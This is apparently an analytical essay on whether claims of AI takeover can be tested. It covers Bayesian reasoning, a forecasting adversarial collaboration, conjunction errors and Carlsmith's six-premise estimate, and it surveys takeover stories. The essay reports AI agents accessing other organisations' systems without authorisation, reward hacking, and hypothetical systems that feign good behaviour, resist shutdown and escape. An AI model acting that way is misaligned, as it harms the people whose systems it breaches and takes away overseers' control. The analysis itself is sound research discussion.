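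A poisoner would share cookies as cheerfully as a generous coworker, so the sharing is almost no evidence either way, and poisoning stays as improbable as it was before. The analogy therefore works only if hostile AI was very improbable to begin with. We have a long record of harmless coworkers but none of harmless superintelligences, so Barnett and colleagues have to base their low initial probability on their theory of training, just as Yudkowsky and Soares base a much higher one on theirs.

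By Bayes' theorem, if a chatbot's bad behaviour makes Yudkowsky and Soares's theory more probable, its good behaviour must make the theory less probable, at least slightly. So they cannot count the six incidents as evidence while ignoring friendly conversations, but they can reasonably say that bad behaviour changes the probability much more. Suppose a test has a 3 percent chance of revealing serious misbehaviour if their theory is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. If the theory starts with a probability of 10 percent, a failed test raises it to 25 percent, while a passed test lowers it only to 9.8 percent.

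But 100 independent passed tests would bring these small reductions together to lower the probability to about 1.4 percent. A hundred conversations with one chatbot are not 100 independent tests, because the same training shaped every answer, so the millions of daily users are weaker evidence than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Still, each new generation of well-behaved systems, trained in a new way, should make Yudkowsky and Soares a little less confident. The percentages in this example are useful only if someone writes them down before seeing the results. A person who chooses them afterwards can make any result fit, which is the problem behind the complaint about reinterpretation.

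### Do the drives have to be alien?

LessWrong user S.K. answered the Mechanize essay paragraph by paragraph, and thinks some AI behaviour is alien after all. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit, and nobody has a good explanation. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode apparently followed a badly written instruction from xAI not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and almost no ordinary person would respond to such an instruction by playing Hitler. The instruction was not a deliberate attempt to trick the model, so S.K. rejects the essay's suggestion that AI systems look alien only under adversarial inputs.

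S.K. also explains the absence of plots. No existing model could survive without humans or take over, so a model with hostile aims would have nothing to gain by trying. Good behaviour would then be about equally likely under both theories, but the same explanation makes the theory hard to test in advance. If hostile systems stay quiet until they can win, the first clear sign of hostility comes too late to help. A supporter who wants an early test has to name an earlier sign, such as concealment inside the model.

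A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues raised a different objection, calling alien preferences a red herring because humans disagree about what they want, so a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too. Another reader replied that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Both points seem right. If AI systems have human drives, Yudkowsky and Soares have lost part of their case, but the core claim could still be true, because people with human drives seize power fairly often.

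Other readers argued over what counts as evidence. One wrote that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so people have to reason about it beforehand. If a person can already think of a way for an AI system to deceive its trainers, a more capable system might too. This is a sensible reason to worry, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty claimed in the book that Barnett and colleagues criticise.

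Another comment dealt with reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. The commenter traced it to *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a paper from 1998, before MIRI existed, although some people credit Yudkowsky or MIRI with predicting it. In the paper, a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal but received no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Researchers with no theory of takeover had been seeing reward hacking for years, so a modern model's cheating on a coding task is weak evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view in particular.

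Some readers tried to settle the dispute with a bet, but someone who expects either extinction or limitless wealth has no use for winnings that arrive afterwards. The sceptic would therefore have to pay perhaps $1,000 upfront and get back about twice as much, adjusted for stock-market growth, if the world was still normal at the end of 2034. One of the negotiators admitted that this would test only how soon powerful AI arrives. It would not test whether such AI would be hostile, which is what the essay disputes.

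### Who has to prove what?

The mathematician Olle Häggström coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for a careless use of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper emphasised that some hypotheses are easier to refute than to prove. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans proves it. A vulgopopperian claims to find a similar imbalance between any two hypotheses, puts the whole burden of proof on the one he dislikes, and accepts the other until someone conclusively proves him wrong.

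Häggström's example is whether human technology could produce superintelligence by 2100. Two computer scientists in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, dismissed every argument that it could, saying each showed a "mere logical possibility". In effect, only an actual superintelligence would have changed their minds. Häggström imagines an opponent with the reverse prejudice, who assumes that superintelligence is coming until somebody proves there is an insurmountable obstacle. He considers both attitudes arbitrary and would weigh the two hypotheses evenly. When Dubhashi compared the worry to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world, Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the black-hole risk was tiny, but nobody had done the same for AI.

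Barnett and colleagues come close to this mistake when they call hidden hostility implausible just because there is no specific evidence for it. A pessimist could equally say that there is no specific evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. But they also give reasons to expect safety, based on how training works and the record of past models, so they carry part of the burden of proof. Placing an equal burden on both sides does not require giving each view a starting probability of 50 percent.

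Evidence for a theory is always evidence against some rival. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a dam will hold when the reservoir is full. Both expect the water to rise, so each wet week counts against a neighbour who predicted a drought but leaves both engineers' theories untested. People who warn about AI takeover are in a similar position. The arrival of AI agents that pursue tasks on their own supports them against those who expected AI to remain a passive tool, but not against Barnett and colleagues, who also expect very powerful AI. People who are sure a takeover will happen should still be able to name some earlier sign of it, just as an engineer who is sure the dam will fail could name seepage at the base when the reservoir is three-quarters full.

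The theory behind an easy call can also make predictions that can be tested early. Take a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 1/2⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. The same physics also predicts that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute, which physicists can check. Barnett's demand is reasonable in the same way. He cannot expect Yudkowsky and Soares to name the route to takeover, but he can ask what their theory implies about weaker AI systems.

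### Two months of looking for a test

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to find early tests together. Its earlier tournament had left AI experts and forecasting specialists far apart, and some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments for long enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, an "adversarial collaboration" with 22 participants. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

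The participants debated on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which the organisers asked them to summarise each other's views. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and might change somebody's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

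| Median answers | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics persuaded hardly any of the concerned participants. Six lowered their estimates, but three of those gave policy responses to AI as the reason.

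One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, calculated how much the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Averaged over the possible answers, the gap would shrink from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5 percent.

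Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how informative the better questions were. A sceptic starts with a 1 percent estimate of catastrophe and thinks some warning sign has a 20 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, his estimate rises to 3.37 percent, and if not, it falls to 0.41 percent. By Bayes' theorem, he must consider the sign about three and a half times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. He treats the claim as testable, but even a fairly strong result leaves his estimate of catastrophe far below 20 percent. They add that this is to be expected, since people who knew of a single decisive question would already disagree less.

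The two groups differed over questions that no result by 2030 was likely to settle, such as how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. So the complaint that a takeover claim predicts too little in the near term has some support, but it also applies to the sceptics' view. The 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, gave their estimates in the weeks after GPT-4 came out, and those estimates may be quite different now.

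### What did the 2026 incidents test?

In 2026, AI agents run by leading laboratories accessed other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The sceptics in the 2023 project had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, and Rosenberg and colleagues list harmful power-seeking among the things they most wanted to know about. The break-ins are relevant here, but they do not show that an agent can copy itself or avoid shutdown, or that it wanted power for its own sake.

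Both sides had made earlier claims that fit the incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that AI systems steer in directions that only mostly coincide with being helpful, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while doing its job is a good example. Barnett and colleagues had written in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and reward hacking was one of their two examples. If an agent broke in because that helped it finish a task or score well on a test, the break-in was reward hacking on a larger scale. Barnett and colleagues also expected developers to notice and correct problems during the middle period, so a break-in that leads to better safeguards fits their account too.

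Even asking whether developers get what they train for does not show which of the two readings is right. If training rewarded agents for finishing tasks by any available means, then agents that ignored a boundary did what training rewarded, though not what anyone intended. One side can call that a fixable mistake in the rewards, and the other can call it the problem they have described all along.

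The incidents do count against the idea that a misbehaving system would always stay quiet until it was sure of winning. S.K. had suggested that models were unlikely to attempt an escape unless they knew it could succeed. Agents that overstepped and got caught evidently didn't wait until they were sure, so supporters of the takeover claim have less reason to say that early evidence is impossible. But outsiders learn only about detected break-ins, so the known cases reveal little about how well an agent could hide.

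Future break-ins could be a better test, though an uneven one. If they become rarer as agents become more capable, Barnett and colleagues will have been right about patching. Yudkowsky could say he expected this too, since S.K. quotes him as saying that companies may well get chatbot-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". If break-ins become more frequent or more serious despite years of patching, that will count against the Mechanize view. Barnett and colleagues have therefore taken the greater risk of being wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares could take an equal risk by saying in advance which problems patches will fail to fix.

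### Does guidance need a pathway?

Dubber and Lazar name a pathway of their own. They worry about military AI cyber agents that would plan and carry out attacks on computer systems without human direction, and they think this danger does not depend on anybody building a superintelligence. Because they have a particular kind of attack in mind, they can recommend particular measures. They want governments to keep such agents away from rogue actors, fund research on defences, and ensure that critical infrastructure has backups that do not depend on computers. The 2026 incidents make cyberspace look like a sensible place to start, although the agents involved were not military.

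People can act on a claim even if it doesn't specify a pathway. A bank can refuse an insolvent firm a loan without knowing how the firm will close. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and S.K. points out that the last chapters of their book are about the international coordination this would require. Their advice is drastic but clear. However, it is of little help to an official who cannot impose a ban and has to choose between guarding laboratories and protecting the electricity grid. Dubber and Lazar's complaint is justified for such decisions, because the official needs some idea of how a takeover would happen.

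### What does "no longer in control" mean?

A prediction can also be untestable because nobody has said what would count as its coming true. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI had helped Anthropic make progress about twice as fast as before. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, responded that he was very worried that humanity "might no longer be in control of our future" within 3 to 12 months. The blogger Zvi collected some of the replies. A commentator who goes by janus asked what would follow if humanity had already lost control three months earlier, and whether people had something concrete in mind, such as AI systems preventing humans from shutting them down. A user called roon, who works at OpenAI, also found the phrase confusing, because some people use it as a euphemism for extinction and others use it for something milder, like gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment is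 a slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over more of the economy, culture and government.

Lifland said only that a takeover might happen, so a year without one would not prove him wrong. It would at least be obvious whether a takeover had happened if the word means extinction, but perhaps nobody could tell if it means that humans have passed a point after which their decisions no longer matter. Zvi distinguishes several such endpoints, and a different observation would rule out each of them.

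| Endpoint | What would show that it has not happened |
|---|---|
| AI has taken over AI research | Human researchers still make decisions that change the next system |
| Human decisions can no longer change the outcome | A later human decision visibly changes it |
| AI systems are openly in charge | Governments and companies still overrule them |
| Everyone is dead | Somebody is alive to check |

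Zvi accepts that the loss of control would probably be gradual but still finds the idea of a point of no return useful. That point may be the most important endpoint for policy, since it is the last chance to act. It is also the hardest to test, because people could go on holding elections and running companies for years after passing it, and would find out only when they tried to change course and failed.

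A precise definition does not always make a claim testable. In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse as unrecoverable if the world's population stayed below one million, or its annual output below one trillion dollars, for at least a million years. Nobody alive in 2100 could check whether that had happened. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. Commenting on the project's summary, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether displacement would include a world in which people defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests. Such a world would satisfy many definitions of losing control, but it would not be a takeover, because its people would have wanted it.

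The reading janus suggested is much easier to check. A laboratory can try to shut down an AI system and see whether the system prevents it. A successful shutdown would show only that humans could still switch off that system at that time, but that would be enough to disprove a prediction that they couldn't.

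## Does added detail make a takeover story improbable?

Added detail makes a takeover story less probable, but readers often find a detailed story easier to believe than a bare claim. Critics and defenders of takeover stories have both tried to correct for this with arithmetic, but the arithmetic is easy to get wrong.

### Why detail persuades

A scenario can never be more probable than the core claim it illustrates, because two events together are never more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break this rule, called the conjunction rule. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in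 the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85 percent chose the second option. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To check, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 other students to rate how likely each statement was on a scale from 1 to 9, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. The error rate fell to 57 percent when the statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, and to 56 percent when students were asked which statement they would bet on. A majority answered correctly only among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and 36 percent of those still made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a description fits their picture of Linda and use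 that in place of its probability.

Adding a plausible cause can also make an event seem more likely, and this matters more for stories about the future. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29 percent made the mistake. Age helps to explain a heart attack, so the two details make a more convincing story when they describe the same man.

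Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which suit numbers that differ by large factors) were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, so the second group rated the combination more than three times as likely as the first group rated the suspension alone.

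But no forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted himself. Someone who read about Poland may have realised that relations could break down in a way he had not considered, and he could then sensibly raise his estimate. But his estimate of a suspension for any reason should rise at least as much. The two groups' estimates are inconsistent with each other, but the results don't show whether one group overlooked Poland or the other gave it too much weight.

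If a scenario raises a reader's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover from 2 to 10 percent, she may have been swayed by vivid writing, or she may have learned of a real danger. To find out which, she can pick the event in the story that changed her mind and look for evidence of it elsewhere. Details such as the company's name or the month of the breakthrough should not have changed her estimate.

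Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating probabilities. Yudkowsky has long agreed. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he warns that extra details can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. This fits his reluctance to say how an AI would win.

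### Eight lottery tickets

Marcus mentions the Linda problem in his review of AI 2027, and tries to break the story's spell by multiplying. He supposes that the scenario needs eight critical conditions, that each has a 5 percent chance, and that they are statistically independent, so that whether one comes true has no bearing on the others. The chance that all eight come true is then

0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹,

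or about 1 in 26 billion. Marcus considers 5 percent generous, perhaps ridiculously so, and concludes that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

He assumes independence "for simplicity", but that assumption produces most of the zeros. In AI 2027, each AI system helps to build the next, so the arrival of one makes the next more likely. The conditions could also share a cause. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI research turns out to be much easier than Marcus thinks, in which case each condition has an 80 percent chance of coming true. Otherwise each has a chance of only about 1 percent. Each condition still has a 5 percent chance overall, as Marcus assumed, but the chance that all eight come true is now about

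0.05 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.8 percent.

A probability of 0.8 percent is over 200 million times his figure. It is still small, and by the conjunction rule it can't exceed 5 percent, however dependent the conditions are. A critic who thinks one necessary condition has a 5 percent chance can therefore argue that the scenario is improbable from that condition alone, without the other seven.

Marcus does not defend the 5 percent figure for each condition, though his examples range widely, from making AI agents reliable and inventing new forms of machine memory to particular political choices, the motives of future machines, and the chance that humans would give up without a fight. He complains, fairly, that a serious forecast would have given a probability for each. But the result depends heavily on those probabilities. If each of eight steps has a 90 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened,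 the chance of completing all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent.

Marcus also assumes that the outcome needs every step. In a footnote, he doubts that car factories could easily switch to making robots in large numbers, as the scenario supposes. If he is right, the scenario is wrong about where the robots come from, but that wouldn't rule out a takeover, because an AI system might still get robots from purpose-built factories or pay people to do the work. A takeover depends much more on AI systems seeking power than on converted car factories.

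Finally, Marcus treats a late step as a failed one when he multiplies, though elsewhere in the review he says that a delay moves the timeline back. Suppose each of eight independent steps has a 50 percent chance of happening on schedule and a 95 percent chance of happening eventually. The chance that all eight happen on schedule is 0.4 percent, but the chance that all eight happen eventually is 66 percent. Someone could therefore be almost sure that the dates are wrong and still expect the events. Allowing for delays addresses Marcus's doubts about dates, such as how soon agents will be reliable, but not his doubts about whether something will happen at all, such as machines choosing to enslave people. A delay may also change how the story ends, because companies and governments could use the extra years to prepare.

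AI 2027 is still unlikely to come true. Even a story with only eight steps, each 90 percent likely, would fail somewhere more often than not, and the scenario contains far more than eight details. Marcus is right that it almost certainly won't happen as written, but the same is true of any detailed account of the next decade, including one in which AI turns out to be safe.

### More than one way to take a step

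Multiplying probabilities along a single chain leaves out the other ways to complete each step. Suppose a step has two independent routes, each with probability p of working. The step fails only if both routes fail, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)². If p is 50 percent, this is 75 percent. Over eight steps, adding the second route to each raises the chance of completing all eight from 0.5⁸, or 0.4 percent, to 0.75⁸, or 10 percent.

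| Chance that each route works | Eight steps, one route for each | Eight steps, two routes for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 120 million |
| 50% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 80% | 17% | 72% |
| 90% | 43% | 92% |

Adding alternative routes raises the probability of a takeover a great deal in the middle of the table but hardly at all at the top. If Marcus's 5 percent were right for each route and the steps were independent, a takeover would still be practically impossible even with a second route for every step. So defenders of the core claim need to show that some ways to take over are reasonably likely to work, not just that there are many of them.

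Defenders can use the two-route figure only when they argue for the general outcome, not for the specific story they wrote. The routes also have to be independent. If an AI system is closely watched, having two ways to get money is little better than having one when both require it to escape notice.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of multiplication is too unreliable to use. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online article, gives as an example a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, from the early free-for-all to a possible fight at the convention. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each stage. Since 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent, he put Trump's chance of the nomination at 2 percent.

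By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied at most a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent. The article criticizes the estimates for the later stages, not necessarily the 2 percent estimate from August, since Trump's success surprised many people. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of passing the fifth should be higher than it seemed in August. Silver had in effect assumed that Trump would be no stronger in the spring than he was in August. Trump then won enough delegates in the fifth stage, and the sixth never took place.

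According to the article, even people who know they should assume the earlier stages succeeded find it hard to do so thoroughly, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, since 95 percent sounds overconfident, and multiplying enough moderate probabilities makes anything look unlikely. They forget that some stages are optional, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can always think of more stages.

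Yudkowsky calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology" and claims that he has never used it. Calling it doomed goes too far, because many long chains really are improbable. If eight football favourites each have a 70 percent chance of winning, a bet that all eight will win has less than a 6 percent chance of paying out. Multiplying the numbers is not a fallacy here, because the matches hardly affect one another and the bet pays nothing if a single favourite loses.

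The name of the fallacy can also become an excuse. Anyone whose story contains many doubtful steps can accuse critics of the multiple-stage fallacy and carry on believing it. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The commenter points out that the following equation is simply true:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C).

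The commenter thinks people go wrong when they treat optional stages as necessary, or when they estimate the probabilities of later stages without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who rejects a low product of these probabilities therefore has to explain which stage is unnecessary or which estimate is too low, and why.

Knowing how earlier stages went doesn't always raise the probabilities of later ones. The same commenter considers a team of AI developers that has noticed and fixed a series of problems, but only after each one appeared. This record should make us less confident that the team will prevent the next problem, which is a bad sign if nobody will get a chance to fix it.

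### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith multiplies probabilities more carefully than Silver or Marcus did. He divides the case for a takeover by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He is concerned with AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems don't have to be superintelligent.

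| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
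| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premises are much broader than the events in a scenario. He doesn't say which company builds the systems, and he puts less weight than many writers on a sudden leap in AI abilities or on a single system dominating the world. His fifth premise covers every way AI systems might end up in control. He lists some things that could help them, such as money, computing power, human labour and social influence, most of which they could get in several ways. An AI system could obtain money through theft, investment or selling services, for example, and could get people to work for it through payment, persuasion or threats. He offers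 these only as illustrations, and expects a real takeover to involve factors nobody is in a good position to foresee.

His broad premises leave room for alternatives, but they don't make a takeover certain. He stresses that seeking power is very different from getting it. A system that outperforms the best individual humans may still lose to well-equipped organisations that have trustworthy AI systems of their own, and factories and laboratories are hard to hide. He can also imagine people containing a series of increasingly serious incidents, after which governments tighten the rules and companies withdraw products. He therefore gives the fifth premise a probability of only 40 percent, even assuming that AI systems have already done enormous damage in pursuit of power.

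The table also separates doubts about whether anyone will build these systems from doubts about what they would do. Given the first two premises, the chance that humanity loses power is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4, or about 10 percent. This is Carlsmith's nearest equivalent to the core claim, and is twice his headline figure. A takeover does not require the sixth premise, because AI systems could take control against people's wishes and still produce a future that some philosophers would consider good.

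Carlsmith calls his estimate of 5 percent "highly-unstable". Adding 10 percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises it to 12 percent, and subtracting 10 points from each lowers it to 1.8 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of such a premise is 40 or 50 percent, so an honest answer covers at least the range from 1.8 to 12 percent. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

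Four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are 40 or 65 percent, and multiplying moderate values like these makes the product shrink. Someone worried about the multiple-stage fallacy might object to that, but the values could be moderate because Carlsmith is unsure. He was aware of the danger and added an appendix on the problems of arguments with many steps. The breakdown is valuable even if the final number isn't, because a reader who thinks 5 percent is absurdly low or high has to say which premise Carlsmith got wrong, and the argument can then be about that premise.

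### Who needs everything to go right?

In Carlsmith's argument, disaster requires a series of things to happen. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, instead thinks that safety does. He expects that getting through the most dangerous period safely will require humanity to clear technical, political and moral hurdles, and writes that "we need a lot of things to go right". If there were six such hurdles and humanity had an 80 percent chance of clearing each one given that it had cleared the earlier ones, its chance of clearing them all would be 26 percent. Disaster would then be likely even if no one had described how it would happen.

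The choice between these descriptions can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose someone multiplies six moderate estimates and gets a 5 percent chance of disaster, as Carlsmith did. She then lists six conditions for safety, gives humanity a 65 percent chance of meeting each, and gets a 7.5 percent chance of safety. If every future is either safe or disastrous, the two results should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to less than 13. At least one of her calculations is badly wrong. Doing both calculations is a quick way to check whether the estimates are reliable, but few people who publish one publish the other.

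Intuition can also err in either direction. Tversky and Kahneman write that people who estimate probabilities by imagining scenarios favour outcomes that a series of likely steps would produce, such as the success of a plan. Such people underrate equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A takeover can fit either description, so people who picture an AI system carrying out a clever scheme will probably find it too believable, while those who picture a laboratory's safety measures failing may not find it believable enough.

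Soares's version is open to the same objections as Marcus's. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimist called Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change as an AI system goes from being correctable to being too powerful to correct, and that developers can't expect to prepare for all of them at the first attempt. His opponent, Simplicia, asks whether he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy. If developers had an independent 95 percent chance of handling each change, their chance of handling all 24 would be 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent. To get 90 percent overall, they would need 99.6 percent for each, which sounds absurdly overconfident.

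Simplicia compares this to an argument that nobody could build a program that makes attractive pictures from written descriptions, because the chance of solving so many separate problems, such as drawing hands, drawing birds and combining colours well, seems tiny. These programs exist because one general learning method dealt with all of those problems. If AI safety is similar, one good training method might handle most of Doomimir's changes together. But a single flaw in the method could also cause two dozen failures.

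Neither side gains an advantage just by dividing the problem into parts. Soares needs to show that the hurdles are necessary and that clearing one does little to help with the next, though he accepts that a thorough enough technical solution might in principle make up for political failures.

### Counting the routes

The AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala developed the opposite of Marcus's argument in a 2018 book chapter. His argument is disjunctive, meaning that a catastrophe is likely because it could happen in many separate ways. He breaks the case for AI risk into questions and looks for several possible answers to each. An AI system might become dangerous through a rapid leap in its abilities or by acquiring a few crucial skills. It might escape its developers' control, or they might give it freedom because that is profitable. There might be one dangerous system or many. Evidence that a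 rapid leap is unlikely therefore counts against only some combinations of these answers.

This is a good reply to a critic who attacks one story and dismisses the rest, but it is prone to an error of its own. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. Suppose there are ten routes to a disaster, no two of which can both happen, and each has a true probability of 2 percent, for a total of 20 percent. Someone who gives each route 5 percent is only 3 points too high each time, but arrives at 50 percent. People rarely write out such a sum. More often, the post observes, they just call the case disjunctive, so nobody sees the estimates behind the claim.

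Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed support theory, which gives psychologists reason to expect this error. Under this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so naming the parts of an event usually makes it seem more probable. People who separately estimate how many deaths are due to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to arrive at a larger total than people who estimate natural deaths as a whole. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same effect when he had political experts work through detailed scenarios about a country's future. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 100 percent. A long list of possible routes could likewise lead readers to overestimate the probability of takeover.

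Adding up the probabilities of takeover stories also gives the wrong total when the stories overlap. Suppose again that there are eight steps, each with two independent routes that have a 50 percent chance of working. Choosing one route at each step gives 2⁸, or 256, stories, each with a probability of 1 in 256. These probabilities add up to 100 percent, but the true chance of getting through all eight steps is 10 percent. The sum is ten times too large because the stories share most of their steps. When one story is possible, many others usually are too, and when both routes fail at any single step, all 256 stories fail. Adding probabilities is correct only for stories that exclude one another, and two takeover stories that differ in one detail seldom do.

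Someone who calls the case disjunctive should therefore say roughly how likely the main routes are and how many would remain if one safeguard worked.

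## What do the detailed narratives say, and what do they claim to be?

The best-known narratives of AI takeover differ in how much they specify and in what they claim to be. Some describe a general process without dates or named actors, and others follow a fictional company month by month. One team presents its narrative as a best guess about the future, one writer presents his as a nightmare that he does not expect to come true, and Yudkowsky and Soares present theirs as an illustration.

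### Stories without a calendar

*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two slow processes by which AI could lead to disaster. He thought failure was more likely to resemble these than the familiar picture of one malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everybody. In the first, AI makes society very good at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as a low number of reported crimes, and people gradually lose the ability to pursue what they actually want, such as safety. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, because such systems have a reason to perform well during testing. They behave well as long as doing so helps them gain influence. Then, during a war or some other crisis, many of them stop cooperating at about the same time, and people cannot recover.

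Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* in 2021. "Multipolar" means that many companies and AI systems share power and none dominates. In his main story, companies automate their management and engineering until they trade mostly with one another, in ways no human can follow. A company that held back would lose business to the rest. Together the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until humans can no longer survive, though no AI system has to plan this. Critch tells several versions of the story, automating management first in one and engineering first in another, and they all end the same way.

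Neither writer gives a date, so neither story can be shown to be behind schedule. To check whether events are following Critch's story, a reader in 2026 can look for automated companies that trade mainly with each other, but cannot tell how many there should be by now.

### Stories with a clock

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, goes through the years 2022 to 2026 in turn. His aim was to write the most realistic future history he could, meaning that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that seemed clearly more plausible to him. In an introduction to his later work, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo recalls that he meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out". The 2021 story therefore contains no takeover. Kokotajlo and his later co-authors say that it got many things wrong but correctly anticipated several others:

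- chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step
- inference scaling, or spending more computing power on each answer
- sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips
- training runs that cost $100 million

That record is some evidence that he could foresee ordinary progress in AI. It doesn't test his judgement about how AI systems would behave if they could seize power, since he stopped before that point.

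*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, is a short story about an AI that comes to identify with Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. The AI emerges from an automated experiment at a large technology company, escapes onto the internet, multiplies and soon destroys humanity. Gwern sets the story in "20XX" and calls it fiction, but fills it with links to real research. Gwern wrote it to help readers imagine a very fast takeover that needs only the kinds of neural networks already known in 2022.

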